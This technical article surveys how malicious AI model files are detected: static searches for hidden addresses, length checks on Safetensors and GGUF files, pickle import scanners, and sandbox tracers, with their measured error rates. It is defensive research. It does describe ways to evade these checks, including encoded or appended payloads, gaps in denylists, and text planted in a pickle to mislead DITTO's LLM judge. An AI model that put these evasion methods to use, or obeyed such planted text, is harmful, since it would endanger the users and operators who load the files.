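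Some addresses are impossible to find this way. A program can store an IPv4 address as four raw bytes instead of text, and a search can't distinguish those bytes from other data because any four bytes form an IPv4 address.

Real weights are not uniformly random, which can make accidental text much rarer. Many models use bfloat16, a number format in which one of a weight's two bytes mainly records how large the weight is. That byte matches a lowercase letter only if the weight exceeds 100 billion billion, and most trained weights are smaller than 1. Any two neighboring bytes include one of these size bytes, so even two lowercase letters in a row should almost never occur by accident.

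Some other formats compress each weight to 4 bits and pack two weights into a byte. Their byte values are spread more evenly, so the estimate for random bytes is probably more accurate for them, though still rough.

In either kind of file, a full web address among the weights is very unlikely to be there by chance, while a short domain ending usually is if the data around it looks random. So it makes sense to search a file's text for all the patterns, but its tensor data only for long ones, such as complete addresses.

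Finding a full address among the weights doesn't prove an attack. TensorFlow variables can hold text, so the inspector should check whether the tensor is supposed to contain text. If the file holds only data, the address can't open a connection unless another program reads and uses it.

### Addresses that belong in a model file

Documentation fields are the most common legitimate place for complete addresses. ggml's specification for GGUF defines seven fields for web addresses. One is for the licence, two are for the model's own homepage and repository, two give the same details for the model it was converted from, and two give them for each parent model. A model merged from three others could therefore legitimately contain 11 addresses. Another field can list links to the training datasets.

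The specification also makes some misplaced addresses easy to recognize. For example, the main licence field should contain only a standard licence name, and a separate field holds the link. An address in the main field is probably the publisher's mistake, but it is worth checking.

An organization could enforce the literal rule by deleting these fields. Debian's manual describes a tool that copies a GGUF file without a chosen field, such as general.url. But deleting the source fields makes it harder for users to trace a model that someone has modified. The copy would also have a different hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. KIberblick advises teams to record the hash of the version they have checked, so they can later confirm they are using the same file. A team that deletes the fields could no longer use the hash to match its copy to the publisher's original.

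A language model's vocabulary is another common source of matches. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a GGUF file includes the model's full list of them. Lists built from web text commonly include "http", "://" and ".com", so a search for "http" will match many harmless models. A search for complete addresses usually avoids these matches because GGUF stores an eight-byte length before each token, which keeps neighboring fragments from forming an address.

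ONNX files can contain names that look like domains. The format groups its operations into sets, and the set for traditional machine-learning methods is called ai.onnx.ml. A scanner could mistake this for a website because .ml is also Mali's domain ending. The software uses the name to find code already on the machine. ONNX's security documentation says the core library needs no network access.

An ONNX model can also keep its weights in separate files, and the main file lists their paths. The ONNX library accepts only paths inside the model's own folder, so a web address in one of these path fields has no legitimate use.

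### The rule restated by location

These examples suggest a more workable version of the rule, in which a model file may contain addresses in fields meant for documentation, but not among its weights or as arguments to a call. The table applies this rule to the main parts of a file.

| Location | What is normal | What needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation fields | Links to the homepage, licence, sources and datasets | A link unrelated to the model or its publisher |
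| Tokenizer vocabulary | Fragments such as "http" and ".com" | A complete, unfamiliar address |
| Chat template | Usually no address | Any address, and the instruction around it |
| Settings that name a file | A path inside the model's folder | A web address or a path outside the folder |
| Arguments to functions and graph operations | Numbers, names and local paths | Any outside address |
| Tensor data | Numbers | A complete address |

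The pickle file that prints "hello" passes that word to the print function. If the word were replaced with a network address, a text search would find the address but would not show which function receives it. Making that connection requires tracing the file's instructions in order.

An address in a documentation field can still be harmful, because a reader might follow a link in the model's description to a malicious website, just as they might follow one on the model's web page. Judging an address by its location in the file is less reliable for pickle files, because code in the file can take text from one place and use it in another. This method works best for data-only formats, whose files contain no such code.

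### Addresses that a search misses

A search can find an address only if the file contains it in readable form. An attacker can hide the address by encoding it, compressing it or having code assemble it at run time.

Encoding can also be a normal part of a format, so it is not by itself a sign of an attack. According to Promptfoo, .keras files store Lambda layers, which are custom Python functions, in Base64. This encoding represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so a scanner will miss an address inside the function unless it decodes the function first.

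Compression causes a similar problem when the compressed data isn't in a standard archive. A scanner can recognize a ZIP file by its first bytes and unpack it. In one of the Mir2k models, the hidden program was compressed without any such identifying bytes. Düzgün found that this removed every signature a scanner might recognize, along with any readable text.

Decoding and unpacking a file can't reveal an address that doesn't exist until code runs. The code might join the address from several pieces. It might also calculate the address or fetch it from another website, as some of the malware that MITRE catalogues does. A search might find one of the pieces, but that piece may look like ordinary text.

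Something has to decode a hidden address before it can be used. A pickle file or a publisher's Python code can include the instructions for decoding it, so a search that finds no addresses is weak evidence that such a file is safe. A Safetensors file contains no instructions, so an encoded address in it does nothing unless another program or a person decodes it. A search that finds nothing is therefore stronger evidence of safety for a Safetensors file.

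Data can also be hidden across the weights. Düzgün cites *EvilModel* (2021), which hid malware in the lowest bits of a model's weights, where changes affect their values least. Data hidden this way leaves no continuous text to find.

A cruder method, replacing a block of weights with text or a program, should be easier to detect in bfloat16 files because ordinary text produces extremely large numbers when read as weights. ModelAudit's check for extreme weight values, which Promptfoo designed to find models with hidden behavior, might detect these numbers too. However, the check mainly covers a model's final layers and is off by default for large language models.

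Some scans miss an address because they don't read the part of the file that contains it. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB, so it would skip a 14 GB file. Other tools read only the end of a file. In the other Mir2k model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a tool that read only the last few kilobytes would have found nothing. An inspector should confirm that the scanner read the whole file before relying on a clean result.

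### Comparing declared and actual length

A scanner can detect hidden data by checking a file's layout, even if it can't identify the data. Safetensors and GGUF files record the size and position of every tensor, so the scanner can calculate how long the file should be and compare that with its actual length.

The Safetensors loader makes this comparison every time it opens a file. Its source code, *tensor.rs* on Docs.rs, includes a small sample file that shows how the comparison works.

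| Part of the sample file | Length in bytes |
|---|---|
| A number giving the header's length | 8 |
| The header, which declares one tensor of four 32-bit integers | 60 |
| The four integers | 16 |
| Total | 84 |

If someone appended a 100-byte message, the file would be 184 bytes long but its header would still account for only 84, so the loader would not open it. The loader also requires each tensor to start exactly where the previous one ends and to have the length implied by its shape and number type.

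When Dahlgren and colleagues reviewed the Safetensors loader in March 2023, it checked that the tensors were consecutive but not that the last one reached the end of the file. The auditors could therefore append other files to create polyglots that were valid both as Safetensors and as Keras, PDF, ZIP or TFRecords (a TensorFlow data format). They rated the problem medium severity. By their follow-up review on April 26, Hugging Face had changed the loader to reject extra data.

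The check protects only people whose software performs it, and other developers have written their own Safetensors loaders, which may not. It also accepts any data that the header declares, so an attacker could list the extra bytes there as another tensor. Someone inspecting the header could then notice that the model's architecture doesn't use that tensor.

GGUF needs a separate check because its usual loaders ignore extra bytes at the end of a file. The copy of llama.cpp's reader on Searchfox, a website for browsing source code, adds up the sizes of the tensors, rejects any tensor that is out of place, and then reads exactly the calculated number of bytes.

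An inspector can do the same calculation and compare the result with the file's length. Suppose the table of tensors ends at byte 5,000,010. GGUF normally starts each block of tensor data at a multiple of 32 bytes, so the data starts at byte 5,000,032. If the tensors take up 4,000,000,000 bytes, including the padding between them, the file should be 4,005,000,032 bytes. If it is 4,016,470,032 bytes, it has 11,470,000 surplus bytes, about the size of the program in the Mir2k files.

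A difference of up to 31 bytes can be harmless, since it may only be padding after the last tensor. Under ggml's specification, this padding should be all zeros, which a scanner can also check. A surplus of several megabytes has no ordinary explanation. Compression and filler do not defeat the size check because it doesn't depend on what the extra bytes contain.

Not every scanner makes this comparison. Promptfoo's list of GGUF checks covers the header, the metadata and the tensors' dimensions, types and alignment, but not bytes after the last tensor. Düzgün released a tool, gguf-radar, that looks for these bytes and can build a clean copy of the file with the weights unchanged. KIberblick, which had not tested the tool, pointed out in late November 2026 that it was only days old and advised users to read its code and run it in isolation.

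A file that is shorter than it declares can also be dangerous. *Bleeding Llama* describes an attack in which a GGUF file declares more tensor data than it contains. The vulnerable model server set aside memory for the declared amount but filled only part of it. The rest held leftover data from the server's memory, which could include environment variables, access keys and users' conversations. The attacker then had the server upload the resulting model, including the leftover data, to a registry the attacker controlled. The file needed no address or code, so a text search would have found nothing, but a length check would have shown that the file was too short.

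## Checking which functions a file would call

Some static scanners do more than search for text. They read a pickle file's instructions, list the functions the file would import if loaded, and compare the names with lists of known functions.

In the pickle file that prints "hello", the import instruction contains the names "builtins" and "print", so a scanner only has to copy them. Newer pickle files often put the module and function names on the stack as text, and a later instruction takes them off to find the function. A scanner then has to track the text on the stack to recover the names. The scanner doesn't import the function in either case.

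PickleScan, an open-source scanner that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, checks which functions a file would call. PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* shows its result for a demonstration model. The result includes the line "global import '__builtin__ eval' FOUND" and a count of dangerous functions. It identifies the function, eval, but doesn't show the text that the file tells eval to run.

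### Forbidden and permitted functions

PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, all open-source, use different kinds of list.

| Scanner | Type of list | A function on no list |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | Passes |
| Fickling | Allowlist | Raises an alarm |
| PickleScan | Both | Appears in the results as unknown |

A denylist works only if it includes every dangerous function. Trail of Bits, the security company that makes Fickling, argues in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that this would require listing dangerous imports from virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice.

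To build an allowlist for machine-learning models, the company inspected the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and kept the harmless ones. It considers an import safe only if it meets four conditions:

- It cannot run code or lead to code running.
- It cannot read or change parts of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or get hold of ones already loaded.
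- It cannot load another serialized file.

The second condition excludes getattr, which some harmless YOLO models need. None of the four conditions is about network connections, so a function that only contacts a server could arguably meet them all. Such a function would still be unlikely to be on the list, because Trail of Bits started from functions that popular models use.

An allowlist also needs regular updates. Promptfoo's *open sourcing modelaudit* notes that the same model can produce different pickle instructions after an upgrade to Python or to a library. A scanner whose allowlist works for models saved with Python 3.10 might therefore flag clean models saved with Python 3.13.

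### Network functions that the lists left out

Python's standard library includes classes for sending mail, reading mailboxes and transferring files. Creating an object of one of these classes with a server's address normally opens a connection to that server at once. A pickle file can create such an object, and the only name a scanner will find in the file is the class's, because the class calls Python's socket functions internally. A denylist that includes the socket functions but not the class will miss the callback.

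Several scanners have had gaps of this kind. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-34* (2025), versions of PickleScan before 0.0.25 did not list ssl, Python's module for encrypted connections. One ssl function fetches the certificate of a server that the pickle file names, so the DNS lookup for that name can carry stolen data to an attacker.

Fickling had a similar gap in its general safety check, which is separate from its allowlist for machine-learning models. GitLab's *Fickling has a detection bypass via stdlib network-protocol constructors* (2026) reports that the check rated files as "likely safe" when they opened connections through the standard library's mail and file-transfer classes. The advisory links to a fix.

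Ali and Case measured how much such omissions matter by running four static scanners on the 41 malicious models they had found on Hugging Face. Fourteen of these models opened outside connections or gave an attacker remote control.

| Scanner | Models detected, of 41 |
|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 |
| PickleScan | 23 |
| Fickling | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 38 |

Ali and Case attribute the low scores of ModelScan and PickleScan partly to network and utility functions missing from their denylists, and partly to file formats the scanners could not read. Fickling detected all 19 plain pickle files, including ones that used mail classes, which suggests that its fix worked. ModelAudit missed three models because it hung indefinitely on files that referred to network modules.

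These scores probably understate how well the scanners handle ordinary attacks. Of the 41 models, 24 have "bypass" in their names, and several name ModelScan as the target. People who set out to defeat a scanner tend to produce files that it misses. The 41 also can't include any attack that Ali and Case's own system failed to find.

### Error rates on a shared test set

Ali and Case made a fairer comparison by running the scanners on all 252 benign and 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues assembled to test PickleBall.

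| Scanner | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Benign files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 |

The misses in each row include a text-classification model that ModelTracer flagged but that has no malicious payload, so not flagging it was correct. Without that model, the scanners missed 4, 8 and 1 of the remaining 83 files.

Kellas and colleagues identified why ModelScan missed the nine files. Five used functions that were not on its denylist, and three loaded a further payload while running, which ModelScan could not inspect in advance. The last contained more than one STOP instruction, and ModelScan did not read beyond the first. Python would normally stop there too, so the instructions after it would run only if another malicious file loaded them in an unusual way.

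PickleScan and ModelScan raised their 16 false alarms because both treat getattr as dangerous. ModelAudit's 91 false alarms had more varied causes. For example, it matched ordinary collections of weights to a pattern for CVE-2026-24747, the memory-corruption flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, and it flagged the names of some model parameters as dangerous Python functions.

Scanners can also fail when they unpack a file differently from the framework that will load it. Some report such failures clearly. According to PyPI, ModelScan returns separate codes for finding a problem, failing to complete a scan and receiving no supported file. An automated system that checks only for the code for a problem would accept files that ModelScan never examined.

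### Two false-alarm rates for PickleScan

PickleScan flagged 6.3% of the benign files in Ali and Case's test. Qin and colleagues report a higher rate of 25.1%, with 177 false alarms among 706 benign files.

The selection of files partly explains the difference. Qin and colleagues chose 685 files because Hugging Face had no valid scan result for them, and the other 21 because Hugging Face had labeled them "unsafe". Hugging Face uses PickleScan, so those 21 were almost certain to trigger it, and all of them did. Even without them, the rate is 22.8%.

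The rest of the gap probably arises because the two teams counted alarms differently. Qin and colleagues later tested PickleScan on a larger collection that adds 253 benign files from Kellas and colleagues, almost exactly the set that Ali and Case used. The published rates imply that PickleScan flagged roughly 95 of those 253, compared with 16 in Ali and Case's test. PyTorch's weights-only loading also refused 95 benign models from that set. Because these two counts are so close, Qin and colleagues probably counted every unknown import as an alarm, while Ali and Case counted only functions on the denylist.

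Under the stricter count, PickleScan also caught more attacks, missing none of the malicious files it could scan in Qin and colleagues' test. A user can therefore choose between the two error rates by deciding how to treat unknown functions.

Hugging Face uses separate labels for the two kinds of warning. Of the recent pickle files that Qin and colleagues studied, it labeled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found no malicious behavior. Most were YOLO models whose files called getattr to rebuild the model.

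### Opposite results for Fickling

Fickling's published results differ even more, although two of the tests used nearly the same files.

| Test | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 0% | 1% |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 0 of 80 | 96 of 254 |
| Ali and Case | 82 of 84 | 252 of 252 |

The most likely explanation is that the teams tested different parts of the program. PyPI's *Fickling* describes two modes. One hooks into Python's pickle module and checks each import against the machine-learning allowlist while a model loads. The other is a general safety check that can also examine a file without loading it.

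Digregorio and colleagues' account of the test describes the loading mode, in which PyTorch unpacks the file and passes the pickle to Fickling, so Fickling doesn't have to parse PyTorch's archive format. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not parse PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions, which suggests that they used the general check. They also used a later version of Fickling, 0.1.11, while Digregorio and colleagues used 0.1.7.

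This result is weak evidence of how well Fickling judges functions. A tool that flags every benign file and almost no malicious ones does worse than chance, usually because of a problem with the setup or with reading the files. In the same paper, Fickling detected all 15 variants in a test that replaced well-known dangerous functions with less obvious ones.

But the general check seems to raise far too many alarms. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of the benign files it could scan. Its default settings permit only a few of Python's built-in types, such as sets, and almost every model imports something from a machine-learning library.

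Trail of Bits' figures are more favorable partly because of its test files. It made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean models, so they don't represent what attackers design. The clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, as did the files used to build the allowlist. Kellas and colleagues' collection includes many YOLO and flair models, which need unusual functions. On that collection, Fickling raised as many false alarms as PyTorch's weights-only loading.

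### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are much rarer on a public hub than in Kellas and colleagues' collection, where one in four files is malicious. Ali and Case ran the static scanners on a sample of 10,000 models, and 565 were flagged by at least one scanner. They inspected the 565 by hand and confirmed that 8 were malicious. The other 557 used functions from the denylists for harmless purposes.

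Only about 1 in 71 alarms (1.4%) was therefore correct. Together, the scanners wrongly flagged just 5.6% of the benign models, but there were so many benign models that these false alarms far outnumbered the attacks.

PickleScan's error rates from the shared test set illustrate the effect. The table applies the same rates to both collections.

| | Shared test set | Sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
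| Malicious files | 84 | 8 |
| Benign files | 252 | 9,992 |
| Correct alarms | 79 | About 7.5 |
| False alarms | 16 | About 634 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 83% | 1.2% |

The sample may contain more than 8 malicious models, because Ali and Case could not confirm attacks that nothing flagged. But even if there were 16 and the scanners had flagged them all, fewer than 3% of the alarms would have been correct.

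Spending ten minutes on each of the 565 flagged models to find the 8 attacks would take about 94 hours. People who see that many false alarms are likely to start ignoring warnings, so reducing false alarms improves security as well as saving time.

### Judging a function by its use

*SafePickle* (2026), a paper about a machine-learning scanner, attributes many false alarms to the "shallow approach" of looking only at imports. Harmless YOLO models and malicious files can both use functions such as getattr, so a scanner has to check what the file does with them. According to Hugging Face, JFrog's scanner also looks at how a file uses the code it contains.

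DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, examines each call in four steps:

1. It starts to load the file with the framework's own loading function, which finds and unpacks the pickle. DITTO takes over before Python carries out any of the pickle's instructions.
2. It simulates the pickle machine. It carries out routine instructions, but replaces any sensitive import, call or alteration with a placeholder that records the operation and its inputs.
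3. It works backward from the sensitive operations and keeps only the steps that contributed to them.
4. It gives those steps to a large language model (LLM), which describes how the file uses each function and judges whether the file is probably benign or malicious.

In the "hello" file, the first placeholder would stand for the imported print function, and the second for the result of calling the first with the word "hello". Nothing would appear on the screen, but DITTO would record the function and the text it was due to receive. If the file named a networking function and an address to call it with, DITTO would record those together too.

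DITTO uses PyTorch's weights-only allowlist to decide which functions need attention, but does not treat a function's absence from the list as evidence of an attack. The simulation also follows changes to Python's registry of numbered import shortcuts. Qin and colleagues made two test files that altered this registry. ModelScan read both files and reported nothing. PickleScan flagged them because they imported an unknown module, but did not identify the system command they would run.

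The third step shortens a model's full record, which can be very long. On average, it cut the record from 2,995 steps to 404. In one malicious model, it cut 258 steps to two, which showed the file importing eval and using it to run code supplied as text. When the researchers skipped the third step, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

The LLM's instructions say that a benign model should call functions only to load its structure and weights. The LLM correctly accepted the YOLO model's use of getattr and another model's use of getattr to look up training settings. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling had flagged both models.

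### DITTO's results

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on PickleBench, their own collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious files. They ran it three times and averaged the results. The error rates in the table cover only the files that each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files scanned | Malicious missed | Benign flagged | F1 score | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
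| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect scanner scores 1. Because the score depends on the share of files that are malicious, DITTO's 0.966 would not hold on a public hub. With a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms in a sample like Ali and Case's, along with at most 8 correct ones. That would still be far fewer than 557 false alarms.

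DITTO still raised 20 false alarms across the three runs. The LLM caused 7 of them: its output gave reasons the file looked harmless but classified it as malicious. In the other 13, the record didn't contain enough information to show that an operation was harmless.

The results also depend heavily on which LLM does the judging (DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default). DITTO made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. With GPT-4.1-nano, it raised only 3 false alarms but missed 24 malicious files, all obvious demonstrations that did things like print a message. Digregorio and colleagues had relabeled similar files as benign in their own test, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack.

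### What PickleBench can show

The researchers who built DITTO also built its test set, and some of their choices favor it. They made nine of the 92 malicious files to demonstrate weaknesses in the other scanners. The benign files include the 21 that Hugging Face had already labeled "unsafe", which put PickleScan at a disadvantage. The researchers had studied all these files before they tested DITTO, and they report no test on files they had not seen.

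PickleBench is good evidence that the method can work. Most of its files are real models from Hugging Face, and the getattr examples show that DITTO can separate harmless uses of a function from harmful ones. It is weaker evidence of how often DITTO would miss new attacks, because most of the malicious files came from Kellas and colleagues' collection, which was already public and consists largely of simple attacks. Even if the 92 files were a random sample of all attacks, DITTO could have a true miss rate of up to about 3% and still plausibly catch all of them.

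The test also doesn't show how well DITTO would detect attacks by people who know that an LLM will read their file. They can include text in a pickle to mislead the LLM, such as a claim that a dangerous call is part of normal start-up. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, hiding an attack among more than 800 harmless steps, and DITTO still detected it. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

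A reviewer can read the steps DITTO extracted instead of relying on the LLM's verdict. These steps come from the simulation, so a misleading message in the file can't remove a call from the record. The two steps in the eval example are quick to read, but the longest record in the test still had 5,103 steps after DITTO shortened it, which is too many for most people to check by hand.

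## Running a model in a sandbox and watching its connections

An analyst can load a model file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record what it does, whereas a static scanner predicts the file's behavior without running it. Running the file makes hidden addresses easier to find, because code needs the real address to connect.

A sandbox is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it harder for hostile code to escape. Netresec's *Installing a Fake Internet with INetSim and PolarProxy* notes that malware analysts usually work in a virtual machine, which they can return to a clean state afterward.

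### What system calls show

A program needs system calls to use the disk or the network, so a tool that records these calls can detect a connection attempt no matter which Python function started it. The table shows the steps a program takes to read a file and send its contents to a server.

| System call | What the program asks the kernel to do | Useful detail in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| openat | Open a file | The file's path |
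| read | Copy data from the file into memory | The number of bytes |
| socket | Create an endpoint for network traffic | The type of connection |
| connect | Contact a server | The IP address and port |
| sendto | Send data | The number of bytes |

Two other calls often matter in an attack. A process uses clone to create another process or thread, and execve to start a different program, such as a command-line shell.

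The connect call contains an IP address, not a domain name. If the code uses a domain name, the first address in the trace may belong to a DNS server. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) prints part of the trace of a malicious file that fetches code from a text-sharing site. The connection in that excerpt goes to a local DNS server, so its address does not identify the site. Programs also normally encrypt web traffic before they pass it to the kernel, so a trace may contain the data only in encrypted form.

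The Linux tool strace records system calls through a feature called ptrace, which pauses the program at every call. A newer feature, eBPF, runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel and slows the traced program much less. Ali and Case write that a monitored program cannot detect eBPF, whereas hostile code may detect ptrace and behave differently.

### An early tracer and its false alarms

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) describe an early tracer for model files in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. Later papers call it ModelTracer. This is the tracer that flagged the harmless text-classification model.

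The tracer ran in a container and recorded from just before a model loaded until just after. It combined strace with a Python feature that records calls between functions. It searched the results for four system calls (socket, connect, execve and chmod, which changes a file's permissions) and for Python's exec and eval. The researchers inspected every match by hand.

The tracer flagged 86 of the 12,973 model files that were run, and 14 of the 86 were malicious. Nine of the 14 opened a reverse shell, using code that matches JFrog's description of goober2. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, and the other two ran harmless commands.

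The other 72 alarms were false. Ali and Case cite this as a false-positive share of 84%, meaning that 84% of the flagged files were harmless. The tracer flagged only about 0.6% of the harmless files, but malicious files were so rare that false alarms still outnumbered correct ones.

All 72 false alarms occurred because the process created a socket, attached it to the machine's loopback address and closed it immediately. Programs use the loopback address to communicate within one machine, so no traffic left the sandbox. Nambiar and colleagues show a similar call in the trace of another harmless model. It is probably the same kind of start-up probe that Digregorio and colleagues traced to a dependency of huggingface_hub. Checking the address as well as the name of the call would have prevented all 72.

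The study provides less evidence about attacks that the tracer missed. Casey and colleagues inspected a random sample of 383 models and found none that were malicious. But if 0.2% of the 12,973 models were malicious, or about 26, a random sample of that size would still contain none of them nearly half the time.

### Model, framework or environment

The loopback probe is a simple example of the main difficulty with tracing, which is working out what caused a connection. According to Ali and Case, a single call to PyTorch's loading function can generate thousands of system calls. These come from the framework, the graphics-processor software, other packages and the operating system's library loader, and they all look alike at the kernel level.

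| Possible cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The model file | A pickle instruction calls a networking function |
| The framework or hub library | The library checks the hub for a newer version of a file |
| The environment | A package tests the machine's networking when Python first imports it |

These categories can overlap. In the StringLookup flaw, Keras's own code opened the connection, but the model file supplied the address. An analyst who checked only which code opened the connection would have attributed it to Keras rather than to the model file.

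A better test is to load a harmless model of the same type in the same sandbox and compare the two traces. Both models should already be on disk, with the hub library in offline mode, so that routine downloads and version checks don't appear in either trace.

Nambiar and colleagues' tool, DynaHug, automates this kind of comparison. It counts the system calls made while a PyTorch model loads, and learns the usual counts from harmless models made for the same task. In the researchers' test on text-generation models, it wrongly flagged 1 of 2,025 harmless models and missed 14 of 2,025 malicious ones. However, the researchers had made 2,000 of the malicious models by inserting attack code into harmless ones.

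DynaHug did much worse in Ali and Case's test on the files that Kellas and colleagues had collected, flagging all 336, including the 252 harmless ones. Ali and Case attribute this to DynaHug having learned only from text-generation models, which made models for other tasks look abnormal. Counting calls also ignores their destinations, so a connection to Hugging Face adds one to the count for `connect`, just as a connection to an attacker does.

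### RE-MOAT's lists of expected actions

RE-MOAT, the system that Digregorio and colleagues built, compares each model with a fixed list of actions for its framework and phase. The lists have 27 different entries in total. A test has five steps:

1. RE-MOAT imports the framework and its libraries, and finishes their start-up work, before it begins recording.
2. It starts the tracer and immediately calls the framework's function for loading or running the model.
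3. It translates each system call into an action, taking the details into account. For example, reading the model's own file and reading the system's password file are different actions.
4. It records a violation if the action is not on the list.
5. It stops the tracer as soon as the framework's function finishes.

The first step keeps most of the environment's activity, including the loopback probe, out of the trace. RE-MOAT does not check whether the remaining actions come from the model's code or the framework's, so it would flag a connection like the one in the StringLookup flaw, even though Keras opened it.

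Each framework needs its own list. While Keras loads a model, it may run uname, a small program that prints details of the operating system. The list for PyTorch doesn't permit this, so running uname while loading a PyTorch model would raise an alarm.

A framework update could add a new harmless action and cause false alarms until someone updates the list. Digregorio and colleagues tested several framework versions without having to change the lists. They estimate that an experienced analyst needs 10 minutes to 3 hours to check a new action, and one to two working days to add a framework.

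For their largest test, the researchers collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. They excluded 10,815 files that needed packages missing from the sandbox. Hostile code in those files might have failed before doing anything visible. They loaded the other 77,974 with the frameworks' own protections turned off. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Some ran system commands and others opened reverse shells.

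This is strong evidence that RE-MOAT raises few false alarms. In Ali and Case's test of static scanners, by contrast, only about 1 in 71 flagged models was malicious. We don't know how many attacks RE-MOAT missed in the large test, because the researchers inspected only the flagged files. They also loaded the models without running inference, so an attack that waits for inference would not have appeared.

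In smaller tests, RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks, including the four that use TensorFlow's own operations, but missed 21 of the 80 malicious files it ran from Kellas and colleagues' collection. Of the 21 missed files, 18 only printed a message or did something similar. The other three contained a syntax error, compiled code without running it, or tried to run a script that wasn't there.

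Tracing harmless models also led the researchers to the safe-mode flaw in Keras's TFSMLayer. When they reported it, the Keras team confirmed the flaw and said they already knew about it.

### ModelShield's tags and patterns

RE-MOAT flags anything unexpected, while Ali and Case's ModelShield looks for sequences of actions they have defined as harmful. To do this, ModelShield has to link each system call to the model operation that was running at the time.

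ModelShield replaces the framework's loading and inference functions with wrappers that do the same job. When a wrapper starts, it writes a tag identifying the operation and phase to a table that the kernel can read. The table links the tag to the current thread, a single line of execution within a process. Whenever that thread makes a system call, an eBPF program looks up the tag and adds it to the record.

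Hostile code often starts other programs, so the tag has to carry over to them. When a tagged process creates a child process or a new thread, ModelShield copies the tag to it. Frameworks also reuse threads for unrelated jobs, so ModelShield updates a thread's tag before each new job. If a system call arrives without a tag, ModelShield looks up the parent process and uses its tag.

A tag shows that a call occurred while a model was loading or running, but not that the model's code caused it. A call from a library that probed the network during loading would get the same tag as a call from a hostile instruction. ModelShield relies on its 195 patterns to tell them apart.

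Each pattern is a series of steps. For example, one pattern for stealing a login key matches a process that opens the key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data. The order of the steps is not enough to identify an attack, because unrelated actions can occur in the same order. Ali and Case give the example of software that reads a system file while looking up a server's address, and separately opens a connection to download weights.

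ModelShield therefore checks that the steps are connected. The process must read the same file that it opened and send data through the same connection that it made. The number of bytes sent must also be plausible for the number read.

Suppose a process reads a 3,000-byte key. Base64 encoding would increase this to 4,000 bytes, and hexadecimal encoding to 6,000. A web request might add a few hundred bytes. A later message of 4,300 bytes would therefore be consistent with theft of the key, but a 150-byte version check would not. The comparison is only approximate, because unrelated data may have a similar length.

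### What ModelShield found

ModelShield scanned 105,000 models on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Of these, 22 acted during loading and 19 acted only afterward, when ModelShield used the loaded object, so a test that only loaded the models would have missed nearly half of the attacks.

Excluding download time, the median analysis took 12.3 seconds, and 90% of analyses took no more than 35.5 seconds. At the average speed, one copy of ModelShield could process about 4,856 models a day and would need about 30 days for the whole scan. Ali and Case used three virtual machines, and limited each model file to 5 GB and each run to five minutes.

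They kept scanning Hugging Face until August 19, 2026, and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164. They describe two of these as real-world malware. ModelShield detected one within an hour of its upload, when it had 126 downloads, and the other after three hours.

In Kellas and colleagues' collection, ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. The table lists the reasons.

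| Reason | Files missed |
|---|---|
| The code only printed a message | 16 |
| The code wrote a file to a harmless location | 4 |
| The code ran but did nothing else that was harmful | 3 |
| The sandbox lacked a package that the code needed | 5 |
| The code was for Windows | 4 |
| The code was faulty or referred to a missing file | 4 |
| The file contained no malicious code | 1 |

Ali and Case argue that none of these was a classification error, because ModelShield flagged every harmful sequence it observed. This is a fair defense of the patterns, but users care whether the whole system works. The nine misses caused by missing packages or the operating system matter most, since those files could have acted on a different machine. When the researchers installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected all five files that needed them.

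A separate test suggests that ModelShield also misses some attacks on the hub. ModelShield detected 5 of the 8 malicious models that static scanners had found in the sample of 10,000. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing harmful with it.

The next table compares the runtime tools on the shared collection. Digregorio and colleagues ran ModelTracer and RE-MOAT, and Ali and Case ran the other two. The totals differ slightly because Digregorio and colleagues excluded three Windows files, relabeled the file without a payload, and included one more harmless file.

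| Tool | What raises an alarm | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | Certain calls and commands | 1 of 254 | 38 of 80 |
| DynaHug | Unusual counts of system calls | 252 of 252 | 0 of 84 |
| RE-MOAT | Any action not on the list | 0 of 254 | 21 of 80 |
| ModelShield | A known harmful sequence | 0 of 252 | 37 of 84 |

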